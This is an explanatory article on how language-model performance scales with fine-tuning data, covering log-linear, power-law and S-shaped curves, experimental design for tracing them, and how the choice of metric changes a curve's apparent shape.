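# How model capability grows with fine-tuning data: log-linear or steeper gains, and what can be extrapolated from them

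## Fine-tuning data curves and the shapes they can take

Developers train large language models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of examples for a task or behaviour, such as solving school mathematics problems. The most common kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the answer or demonstration paired with each prompt. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study.

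Fine-tuning examples take money and labour to produce, so anyone who fine-tunes a model wants to know how much another thousand, or another million, would improve it. The usual tool is a data curve, which plots performance against the amount of fine-tuning data, with everything else held as fixed as possible. Machine-learning researchers have long called such plots "learning curves", which Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define as expected performance on unseen data at each training-set size. Many researchers also use the name for a plot of performance against training steps within a single run, whereas each point on a data curve normally comes from a separate run.

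The vertical axis usually carries one of two measures. Loss is the average penalty for the probability that a model gives to the correct text. For a prompt $x$ and a correct answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, write it as

$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\log P(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)$$

and average over the test examples. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at nine tenths the loss is 0.11. Lower is better. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model gets right. The two can move separately. If the probability of a correct answer climbs from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the loss falls a long way while the model still gets the question wrong nearly every time.

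The horizontal axis counts training examples, which vary greatly in size. For a mathematics model, an example may be one worked solution. For an agent, a model that acts over many steps by running commands or editing files, an example is a trajectory, the full record of its steps on one task. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent's success rate at fixing software problems rose from 6.2% before fine-tuning to 57.8% as the training set grew to 60,000 samples. Those agents took around a hundred turns on an average task, so a thousand trajectories contain far more data than a thousand short answers.

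### Log-linear, power law and log-sigmoid

Write $D$ for the number of examples and $P$ for performance. A log-linear curve has the form

$$P = a + b\log_2 D,$$

so performance rises by the same $b$ points with each doubling of the data, or by about $3.3b$ with each tenfold increase. It gives a straight line when only the data axis is logarithmic, that is, when equal distances along the axis stand for equal multiplications. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Brain-0.6*, produced a fairly clean example. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to locate and count objects in images, using successive data releases of 0.26 million to 1.55 million samples. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 69.3 to 75.4, about 2.4 points per doubling, with a correlation of 0.99 to the fitted line. Each release also added new kinds of task or image, so the line describes growth in number and variety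 together.

A log-linear curve flattens when plotted on an ordinary data axis, so it is easy to mistake for a plateau. But a curve that is still rising isn't necessarily log-linear. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes its curve as showing no saturation, with the score climbing from 13.7 for the base model to 20.2 at 1,000 examples and 22.8 at 9,625. That curve is already flatter than log-linear, because the last, nearly tenfold increase in data added 2.6 points, while an earlier increase of at most tenfold added 4.2, taking the score from 16.0 to 20.2.

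A power law makes a quantity proportional to the data size raised to a fixed exponent:

$$y = cD^k.$$

A power law, $y = cD^k$, is a straight line with slope $k$ when both axes are logarithmic, because $\log y = \log c + k\log D$. If $y$ is loss or an error rate, $k$ is negative and each doubling of $D$ reduces $y$ by the same fraction. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) shows lines of this kind for models that predict answers to opinion polls, with the distance between predicted and human answers on the vertical axis. If $y$ is accuracy, $k$ is positive and each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fits this form, written as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, to accuracy in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

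A power law can describe either accuracy or error, and the two resulting accuracy curves bend in opposite directions on a logarithmic data axis. Each doubling of the data adds more points of accuracy than the last if accuracy follows a power law, and fewer if error does. A curve described only as a "power law" could therefore be steeper or flatter than log-linear.

A log-linear curve and a power law in accuracy will both pass 100% if the data grows far enough. The log-sigmoid avoids this. It is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the data that levels off at a ceiling:

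$$P = P_0 + \frac{A-P_0}{1+(M/D)^B}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting level, $A$ is the ceiling, $M$ is the amount of data at which half of the total gain has been reached, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with compute in place of $D$. The middle of the curve looks straight on a logarithmic data axis. The whole curve is straight only when $(P-P_0)/(A-P)$, the gain so far divided by the gain still to come, is plotted against $D$ with both axes logarithmic, which requires knowing the ceiling in advance. In controlled supervised fine-tuning experiments on mathematics problems, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that performance at a fixed difficulty improves with more data until it reaches a ceiling.

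Authors use these shape words loosely. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that "exponential" and "power-law" are meaningful descriptions of a curve only once the author has named the quantity on the horizontal axis. *TurtleAI* (2026), a study of models that write code to reproduce drawings, enlarges its training set about 9.7-fold with each round of data generation. It describes the gains as linear in dataset size on one test, nearly exponential on another and flat after the first round on a third. Those words seem likely to describe the plot against rounds. If so, "linear" means log-linear in the number of examples and "exponential" means a power law in accuracy, because every round multiplies the data by the same factor. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of document search, reports fitting a log-linear curve after registering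 a plan to fit a power law and, unusually, notes that the two are different functional forms.

Deep learning researchers have described gains from data as both logarithmic and power-law since at least 2017. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pre-trained an image model on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million labelled pictures and found that its performance at detecting and outlining objects grew with the logarithm of the number of pictures. Five months later Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported power laws for error in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, mostly with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, and called the logarithmic conclusion curious. The two findings may disagree less than they seem to, because over a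 thirtyfold range of data, an error with an exponent of −0.07 strays from a straight line on a logarithmic data axis by less than 1% of its starting value. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a power law relating the loss of language models to model size and data. Lin and colleagues later amended this kind of law for fine-tuning, where a flat early part (the pre-power phase) can precede the power law.

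### What "sharper" can mean

Someone who calls a data curve "sharper" may have any of three things in mind, and they lead to different forecasts.

One meaning of "sharper" is a larger slope. A curve that gains five points per doubling of the data is sharper in this sense than one that gains two, though both are log-linear. Hestness and colleagues similarly use "steepness" for the exponent of a power law, which is the slope when both axes are logarithmic. A larger slope raises the forecast, but the forecaster still extrapolates along a straight line.

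Another shape has a slope that grows with data, so the curve bends upward on a logarithmic data axis. "Steeper than log-linear" refers only to this shape. Raghavendra and colleagues report it for the larger models in the Llama families, whose performance "curves upwards" as the training set grows. They limited the number of training runs for their 70-billion-parameter models because of the cost, so there is little evidence for the upward bend at the model size where it is most interesting.

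"Sharper" can also mean a sudden jump, where performance hardly changes over a range of data sizes and then climbs quickly. Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart. The classifiers did no better than random guessing until they had about 25 pictures per kind, then improved along a power law. A forecaster with measurements from only the flat part would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

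A curve can be steeper than log-linear and still give diminishing returns per example. Suppose accuracy is proportional to $D^{0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.13, so the points gained per doubling keep growing. A model that scores 20% after 1,000 examples scores about 30% after 10,000 and about 45% after 100,000. The first 10 points take 9,000 extra examples and the next 15 take 90,000, so the gain per thousand examples falls from about 1.1 points to 0.17. The curve bends upward when plotted against the logarithm of the data and downward on a linear axis.

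Log-linear growth is very slow, because the gain from one more example shrinks in proportion to $1/D$ as the number of examples $D$ grows. A curve counts as steeper than log-linear if that gain shrinks more slowly than $1/D$, as it does for a power law in accuracy with any positive exponent. Only with an exponent above 1 would each new example add more than the one before it.

### Two measurements and four forecasts

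Suppose a developer measures 20% accuracy after 1,000 examples and 30% after 10,000. All four curves below pass exactly through both points. For simplicity, the two S-curves start from zero.

| Curve | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Power law in accuracy | 20% | 30% | 45% | 67.5% | 101% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% | 68% |
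| S-curve, ceiling 35% | 20% | 30% | 34% | 35% | 35% |

The log-linear curve adds ten points for each tenfold increase in data. The power law multiplies the score by 1.5 each time, which gives an impossible 101% at ten million examples. On the S-curves, each tenfold increase multiplies the ratio of the score to the points remaining below the ceiling by a constant factor. With a ceiling of 100%, that ratio goes from 20/80 to 30/70, a factor of about 1.7, and another tenfold increase brings the score to 42%. With a ceiling of 35%, it goes from 20/15 to 30/5, a factor of 4.5, and another tenfold increase brings the score to about one point below the ceiling. A power law in error would be a fifth candidate. The error falls from 80% to 70%, and repeating the same proportional drop gives accuracies of about 39% and 46% at the next two sizes.

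The good fit here is no evidence that any of the forecasts is right, because each formula has two free parameters once the ceiling of each S-curve is set, and two measurements will always determine them exactly. At a million examples, the four forecasts range from 35% to 67.5%, which could easily be the difference between a useful system and a useless one. A third measurement at 100,000 examples would probably distinguish the S-curve with the low ceiling from the other curves. It would do less to separate the others, because the log-linear curve and the higher S-curve differ by two points there, and sampling error on a test of 500 questions is about two points either way.

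Even if an upward bend were real, the curve's long-run shape would remain uncertain. The S-curve with a ceiling of 100% is steeper than log-linear until its midpoint, at roughly 370,000 examples, then begins to flatten.

In two reinforcement learning studies, which used computing power instead of fine-tuning data on the horizontal axis, some curves fitted to the earlier part of a training run overshot the later results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted log-linear and log-sigmoid curves to two runs that began from the same base model. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When both runs were extended to almost twice the computing power, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off below it. Khatri and colleagues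 found a larger error when they fitted a power law with a ceiling to the first half of a long run. The power law predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%, about where their S-curve had predicted.

An S-curve does not help a forecaster whose measurements have not begun to level off, however. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated ceilings only for its 20-million-parameter models, the only ones whose runs had begun to saturate, and estimated that doing the same for larger models would take roughly ten times more computing power per run. Theory does not supply a default formula either, since Viering and Loog conclude from their review that no universal model of learning curves exists. Forecasters have to choose a formula using further measurements, because fit to the existing ones is a weak guide. *Learning Curves for Decision Making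 in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the formula that best fits the measured sizes is not always the one that best predicts a larger size.

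## Planning the training runs that trace a curve

Additional training runs improve a forecast only if they differ in little besides the amount of data. This is hard to arrange because a larger dataset usually also means more training steps, a different best learning rate and often a different mix of examples, and any of these can change the shape of the curve on its own.

### What to count

"Amount of data" could mean distinct examples, tokens, or examples counted again each time the model sees them. The choice can change the total severalfold. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) matched a fine-tuning dataset to a reinforcement learning run in three ways. Matching the number of solvable problems gave 9,963 examples, matching the number of correct solutions per problem gave 39,623, and matching all solutions gave 138,264, including 98,641 wrong ones.

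Adding new problems to a dataset doesn't have the same value as adding new solutions to old ones. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven datasets, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, that varied in both the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. Increasing either number helped, but adding problems helped more. A curve traced mainly by adding solutions will therefore probably have a smaller slope than one traced by adding problems, even if both are plotted against the number of examples.

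Token counts matter most when comparing datasets. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained on 5,000 examples from each of four business datasets, whose examples differed about twentyfold in the number of tokens the model had to learn. The token-heavy datasets ended with higher loss, so the study compares improvements over the base model instead of raw losses. Within one dataset, random subsets have similar average lengths, so counting examples or tokens gives nearly the same curve. The number of unique examples is a sensible default for the data axis, with token counts reported alongside.

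### Sizes, subsets and repeat runs

The dataset sizes should grow by a constant factor, usually two, because log-linear and steeper curves differ in their gain per doubling. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used nine sizes from 200 to 51,200 examples. The nine sizes total 102,200 examples, so with the same number of epochs per run, the whole series takes only about twice the compute of the largest run alone.

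Increasing the number of samples by equal amounts between runs makes it easier to mistake a log-linear curve for a plateau. *SWE-Master* reports that gains began to level off beyond 48,000 of its 60,000 samples. But going from 48,000 to 60,000 is only about a third of a doubling, so even a log-linear curve would gain only about a third as much there as it does over a full doubling.

Kopiczko and colleagues also nested their subsets, so that each contained all the smaller ones. Nesting removes some noise from the comparison between neighbouring sizes, because half the examples stay the same, but an unusually good first batch then affects every later point. A reasonable compromise is to shuffle the whole pool several times and cut a nested series from each shuffle. The spread between series still understates the uncertainty near the full pool size, because two random halves of the pool share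 about half their examples, and at full size every series is identical.

Repeat runs matter because training is partly random. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of image models, first concluded from single runs that LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, matched full fine-tuning only above a certain model size. With three runs per setting, the match no longer depended on model size.

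A bend is harder to measure than a slope. With scores $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ at three successive doublings, the bend is the second gain minus the first:

$$(P_3-P_2)-(P_2-P_1)=P_3-2P_2+P_1.$$

If independent runs at each size vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the bend has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 points. Reducing that to half a point takes 24 runs at each size. Testing more sizes lowers the number of runs needed at each, but with only one run per size, a bend of a point or so is weak evidence that the underlying curve bends. Runs at small sizes take the least compute to repeat, but a single lucky run at the largest size can create an upward bend by itself.

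### Retuning the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Tuning it only on the largest dataset makes the small runs perform worse than they could, so the curve comes out too steep. The curve comes out too flat if the rate is tuned only on the smallest dataset.

It is unclear how much the best learning rate changes with the amount of fine-tuning data. In pre-training, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that it fell in proportion to $T^{-0.32}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens, or by about a fifth per doubling. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the best rate for large pre-training runs was higher than the rate extrapolated from small runs. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate rose with token count across their four fine-tuning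 datasets, about twofold for full fine-tuning, but the datasets with more tokens had longer examples rather than more examples. Because these results disagree, the safest plan is to try several rates at the smallest, middle and largest dataset sizes, and at every size if the best rate differs among those three.

Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, largely avoided the need to tune the learning rate for small document-search models. They trained each model until its loss on held-out data began to rise, then recorded the lowest value. At a given data size, these lowest losses differed by only about 0.02 on average across a sixteenfold range of learning rates, while increasing the data from 5,000 to 320,000 examples lowered the loss by about 0.65. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, still needed adjusting because its best value halved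 with each doubling of the data.

### Full fine-tuning or adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ sets how many parameters the adapter has. A low-rank adapter can be too small to hold everything the model could learn from the data. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that loss fell linearly with the logarithm of training steps for full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters. Lower-rank runs left that line, and they tended to leave it later when the rank was higher.

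The AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) found the same effect on a data curve. It trained models to write clinical notes from 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples, and performance rose log-linearly. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning. Someone who had used only rank 4 could have mistaken the adapter's limit for a limit of the data.

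A rough calculation can warn of this. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage of about 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model holds about 80 million bits, so rank 4 would hold about 20 million and rank 8 about 40 million. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical text contains around one bit per token. Baseten's 30,000 examples, with about 1,000 output tokens each, would therefore contain roughly 30 million bits, which falls between the capacities of ranks 4 and 8. The close agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation counts the bits needed to memorise the text, and learning the task takes fewer.

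Repeating the largest run with a higher rank or with full fine-tuning directly checks whether the adapter is flattening the curve. The new run needs its own learning rate, because *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) found that larger ranks need lower rates and that failing to retune can look like a loss of capacity. A gap between adapters and full fine-tuning that widens with data would flatten the adapter's curve, but a small, constant gap would not change its shape. O'Neill and colleagues found lower loss with full fine-tuning in all 72 matched comparisons, though adapters typically achieved 98% of its improvement.

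### Why checkpoints do not replace separate runs

A long training run produces checkpoints, saved copies of the model at intermediate steps. Plotting their scores seems to give a data curve from only one run, and some published curves, including the one for the OpenSWE software agents, have training steps on the horizontal axis.

One problem is that training steps mix new data with repeated data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions, with 256 examples per update and eight passes through the dataset. The first 80 of the 640 updates covered every example once, and the other 560 repeated them.

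The learning-rate schedule causes another problem. Most runs reduce the rate towards zero by the final step, which lets the model settle, but an early checkpoint hasn't had that reduction. At the standard rate for their adapters, O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with a falling rate had a lower loss than constant-rate runs in all six comparisons, by 0.045 on average.

Scores from early checkpoints can even be misleading about whether training helps or hurts. Ren and colleagues found that scores on several tests outside mathematics, including coding and science, first dropped and later rose above the base model's level. A reader who saw only the early scores would have concluded that the training did harm.

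Checkpoints from one run best approximate a data curve when the run makes a single pass over the data at a constant learning rate, as in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. Each step then trains on new examples, and no checkpoint benefits from learning-rate decay. The checkpoints are therefore comparable with one another, but they may all understate what a run that finished with decay would achieve.

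### Repetition against new examples

Even with separate runs, experimenters have to decide how many passes each run makes over its data. Kopiczko and colleagues show that this choice matters a lot. They fine-tuned three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on long chain-of-thought examples, in which a stronger model reasons at length before answering. They varied the dataset size from 200 to 51,200 examples and the number of passes from 1 to 256, using one example per update and at most 51,200 updates per run. Each combination was a separate run with its own schedule.

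The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At 51,200 updates, Olmo3-7B scored 17.7% on AIME 2024, 22.3% on AIME 2025 and 11.5% on GPQA after one pass through 51,200 examples. After 16 passes through 3,200 examples, it scored 42.3%, 39.2% and 34.0%. Averages over the three tests show where repetition stopped helping:

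| Passes | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B improved very little beyond 16 passes over the training data. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 passes and Qwen3-4B at 8, and both then declined. All three models stopped improving at about the point where their top prediction matched nearly every token of their training answers.

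Much of the improvement on GPQA came from the model learning to finish its answers. The 11.5% score is well below the 25% expected from random guessing because attempts that never reach an answer get no credit. In a separate breakdown of Olmo3-7B's answers, where total scores were somewhat higher, the one-pass model completed 31% of its attempts and the 16-pass model completed 99%. Among completed attempts, the one-pass model was right slightly more often, 43% of the time compared with 41%.

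The study compares repetition with new data at a fixed number of updates, and no run gave 51,200 examples 16 passes, so it doesn't show that new data is useless. Ren and colleagues came closer to that comparison, with 640 updates in each run. Eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, against 48.0% for one pass through about 20,000. Eight passes through the full 20,000, with eight times as many examples per update, gave 66.0%.

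For a data curve, the number of passes changes the slope as well as the height. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by either a strong or a weak "teacher" model, and measured what four times as much data added:

| Passes | Unique examples | Strong teacher | Weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 → 25,600 | 10.6% → 13.3% | 2.2% → 3.8% |
| 4 | 1,600 → 6,400 | 22.1% → 24.1% | 6.9% → 6.5% |
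| 16 | 400 → 1,600 | 26.1% → 35.5% | 20.6% → 20.8% |

With the strong teacher, each doubling of the data added about 1.4 points at one pass and 4.7 points at sixteen. Part of this gap may be due to the different ranges of dataset size. Still, a curve measured at a fixed number of passes supports a forecast only for more data at that number of passes. At one pass, the runs on small datasets may have too little training as well as too little data.

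Keeping the number of updates fixed is worse. A reader who treated the first table as a data curve would conclude that increasing the data from 3,200 to 51,200 examples cuts Olmo3-7B's score by more than half.

A better plan is to find the best number of passes at each size, using validation questions excluded from the final score. The best number depends on the task. O'Neill and colleagues found no benefit beyond about two passes on their business tasks, while Liu and colleagues found gains up to the fifth pass on long mathematics and coding solutions. The stopping rule should also use the measure plotted on the vertical axis. In the repetition study, loss on held-out examples rose while test accuracy improved, so Fu and Zhan's rule of stopping at the lowest loss would have ended those runs too early.

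The best number can also depend on what happens to the model next. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that early checkpoints make better starting points for reinforcement learning.

### Leakage and changing data

Benchmark leakage, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can produce an upward bend in the curve that looks real. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains the answers to 50 of the 500 questions in a test, all of which the model would otherwise get wrong. A random subset of 1,000 examples contains 0.5 of these answers on average, a subset of 10,000 contains 5, and the full pool contains all 50. If the model memorises the answers it sees, leakage raises its score by an average of 0.1, 1 and 10 percentage points at the three sizes.

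Liu and colleagues removed any training example that shared a run of nine consecutive words or tokens (a 9-gram) with a test question, but a reworded question can pass such a filter. The clearest sign of leakage is a bend that disappears on questions written after the training data was collected. Leakage into pre-training data instead raises the base model's score, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add. Thinking Machines Lab chose a Llama model for some mathematics experiments because the Qwen models' pre-training data had already improved their mathematics.

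Changes in data quality can make a curve flatter or steeper. If a developer uses the best examples first, each larger set adds worse ones and the curve flattens early. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that doubling a fine-tuning set with data of mixed quality barely changed average accuracy and lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.92%. It also found that enlarging a set by just 0.4% with high-quality examples raised the average.

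The test set can favour one way of selecting data. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning of Code Agents*, compared training on trajectories ranked highly for quality with training on random ones. The two sets gave almost the same loss at 500 trajectories, but at 2,000 the high-ranked set's loss was 3.6% lower. The test trajectories came from the top tenth of the same ranking. On randomly chosen test trajectories, both sets gave a loss of 0.394 at 2,000, so the high-ranked set's steeper curve seems to reflect a closer match between its training data and the test data.

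A data mixture can change as runs get larger even if its proportions stay fixed, because examples from small sources repeat more often. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) makes this point about pre-training, and the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning. If a tenth of the training examples must come from a source with only 500, a run of 5,000 uses each of them once and a run of 50,000 uses each ten times.

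To test whether the data's quality or mixture changed as the dataset grew, one can retrain on a random half of the final pool. If the score differs from the original half-size point by more than the usual variation between runs, the original curve reflects a change in the data itself as well as its amount.

### More trajectories or more environments

Planning training runs for agents also involves choosing whether new data comes from familiar settings. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules: what actions the agent can take, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Trajectory scaling adds records of agents working while the tasks and rules stay much the same. Task scaling adds new goals or starting conditions under the same rules, and environment scaling adds environments with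 new rules.

Curves plotted against the number of trajectories can measure different things. Ten thousand trajectories could be a hundred attempts at each of a hundred tasks, or one attempt at each of ten thousand tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that more trajectories and tasks mainly improve an agent within the rules it knows, and that coping with unfamiliar rules requires more environments. Their paper is a position paper, so the claim still needs testing, which can only be done in environments absent from training.

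Authors also count environments differently. Han describes SWE-smith, a training collection of more than 50,000 software tasks from 128 code repositories. Many software researchers would call each repository an environment. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a new repository arguably adds tasks but no new environment if the agent uses the same commands and gets the same kind of feedback.

A developer can separate the effect of environment variety from that of data volume by holding the total at 8,000 trajectories and comparing 100 environments with 80 trajectories each, 400 with 20, and 1,600 with 5. If the score in unseen environments rises with the number of environments, variety accounts for some of the gain that a developer who counted only trajectories would attribute to volume.

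### What a published curve must disclose

A reader can build a forecast on a published curve only if its authors disclose:

- the unit on the data axis, with the numbers of unique prompts, answers per prompt and training tokens at every size, and for agents the numbers of tasks and environments;
- the base model and its score before fine-tuning;
- how they chose each subset, whether the subsets are nested, and the share of each data source at every size;
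- the number of passes, examples per update and total updates at every size;
- the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, and the sizes at which they tuned them;
- whether each point is a finished run or a checkpoint, and how they decided when to stop;
- whether they used full fine-tuning or an adapter, with the adapter's rank, the layers it covers and a higher-capacity comparison at the largest size;
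- the number of runs at each size and the score of every run, including failures;
- the number of test questions, the limit on answer length and the share of answers that the model finished;
- how they checked for leakage and how many examples they removed.

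## Choosing how to measure performance

The shape of a data curve depends partly on what the developer plots on the vertical axis. The same trained models can give a flat, log-linear or steep curve, and each would be accurate.

### One improvement on several scales

Suppose that each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data halves a model's loss, and that every token of a correct answer has the same loss $L$. The model then gives each correct token a probability of $p=e^{-L}$, which corresponds to log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It writes a ten-token answer correctly with probability $p^{10}$. On a question with two one-token options, it picks the right one when $p$ exceeds one half.

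| Examples | Loss per token | Probability of correct token | Log-odds | Ten-token answer fully correct | One two-option question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.03% | wrong |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.71 | 1.8% | right |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.51 | 13.5% | right |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 2.25 | 36.8% | right |
| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 2.97 | 60.7% | right |

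The loss follows a power law. With each increase in fine-tuning data, the probability of a correct token rises by less (22, 15, 9 and then 5 points), while its log-odds rise by 0.7 to 0.9, which is close to log-linear. The success rate on the full ten-token answer rises by 2, 12, 23 and then 24 points. On a test of 500 such questions, the model trained on 1,000 examples would most likely score zero, so the ability would seem to appear from nothing.

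Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this kind of calculation with model size in place of data. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates how much a strict measure delays visible progress. If the error on each part of an answer shrinks in proportion to $D^{-\alpha}$, an answer with $k$ parts needs about $k^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data as a one-part answer to reach the same score. In the table, $\alpha$ is about 0.3, so a ten-token answer needs roughly 2,000 times as much data as a single token.

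Real benchmarks mix questions of different lengths and difficulties, but they can still show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power law in pre-training compute on twelve benchmarks, which makes accuracy itself an S-shaped curve. The ten-token score in the table behaves the same way, because its negative logarithm is ten times the loss.

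For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first removed the score that a model would get by guessing:

$$P' = \frac{P-P_{\text{chance}}}{1-P_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Correcting for guessing on a test with four options turns 40% into 20% and 55% into 40%, so a gain of three-eighths becomes a doubling. A log-linear curve stays log-linear after this correction, which only shifts and rescales the scores. A power law in accuracy does not remain a power law, so anyone who fits one to a multiple-choice test has to say whether they used raw or corrected scores.

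### From steps to whole tasks

A task of many steps works like an answer of many tokens. If a model gets each step right with probability $x$, independently of the others, and every step has to be right, it completes a $k$-step task with probability $x^k$. Suppose accuracy per step rises by two points with each tenfold increase in data:

| Examples | Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Task points per extra step point | Longest task at 50% success |
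|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 12% | 2.7 | 6.6 steps |
| 10,000 | 92% | 19% | 4.1 | 8.3 steps |
| 100,000 | 94% | 29% | 6.2 | 11.2 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 44% | 9.2 | 17.0 steps |

The step curve is log-linear and the task curve is steeper, with gains of about 7, 10 and 15 points. The fourth column is the derivative of $x^k$, which is $kx^{k-1}$. It grows with $x$, so the same small improvement per step is worth more to a model that is already good. The last column comes from fixing the success rate at $c$ and solving $x^k=c$ for the length:

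$$k=\frac{\log c}{\log x}.$$

A forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, uses this arithmetic to argue that scaling is worth the cost even though each further unit of accuracy takes exponentially more data and compute. It argues that economic value lies mainly in long tasks, where the gains compound, and that critics who think the spending stops making sense at some level are relying on benchmarks that mostly test one step or a few. The post states two assumptions, that steps succeed independently and that the task fails if any step does.

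The post then described success as improving exponentially with the length of the task. A commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that $x^k$ is a polynomial in the step accuracy $x$ and that an exponential would be $k^x$, and offered the formula for the longest feasible task instead. That length grows faster than linearly as $x$ rises, and the post's author amended the final paragraph to match.

The post may have had in mind a related effect that is exponential in the number of steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 92% multiplies the success rate on a $k$-step task by $(0.92/0.90)^k$, which is 1.6 for 20 steps and 9 for 100. But on the 100-step task, success rises only from 0.003% to 0.024%, which is still too low to be of much practical value.

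The arithmetic also doesn't show that the gains are worth their cost. Returns per example still diminish, since the first 9,000 extra examples add 7 points on the 20-step task and the last 900,000 add 15. Whether those 15 points are worth paying for depends on the price of an example and the value of a finished task, and the post estimates neither.

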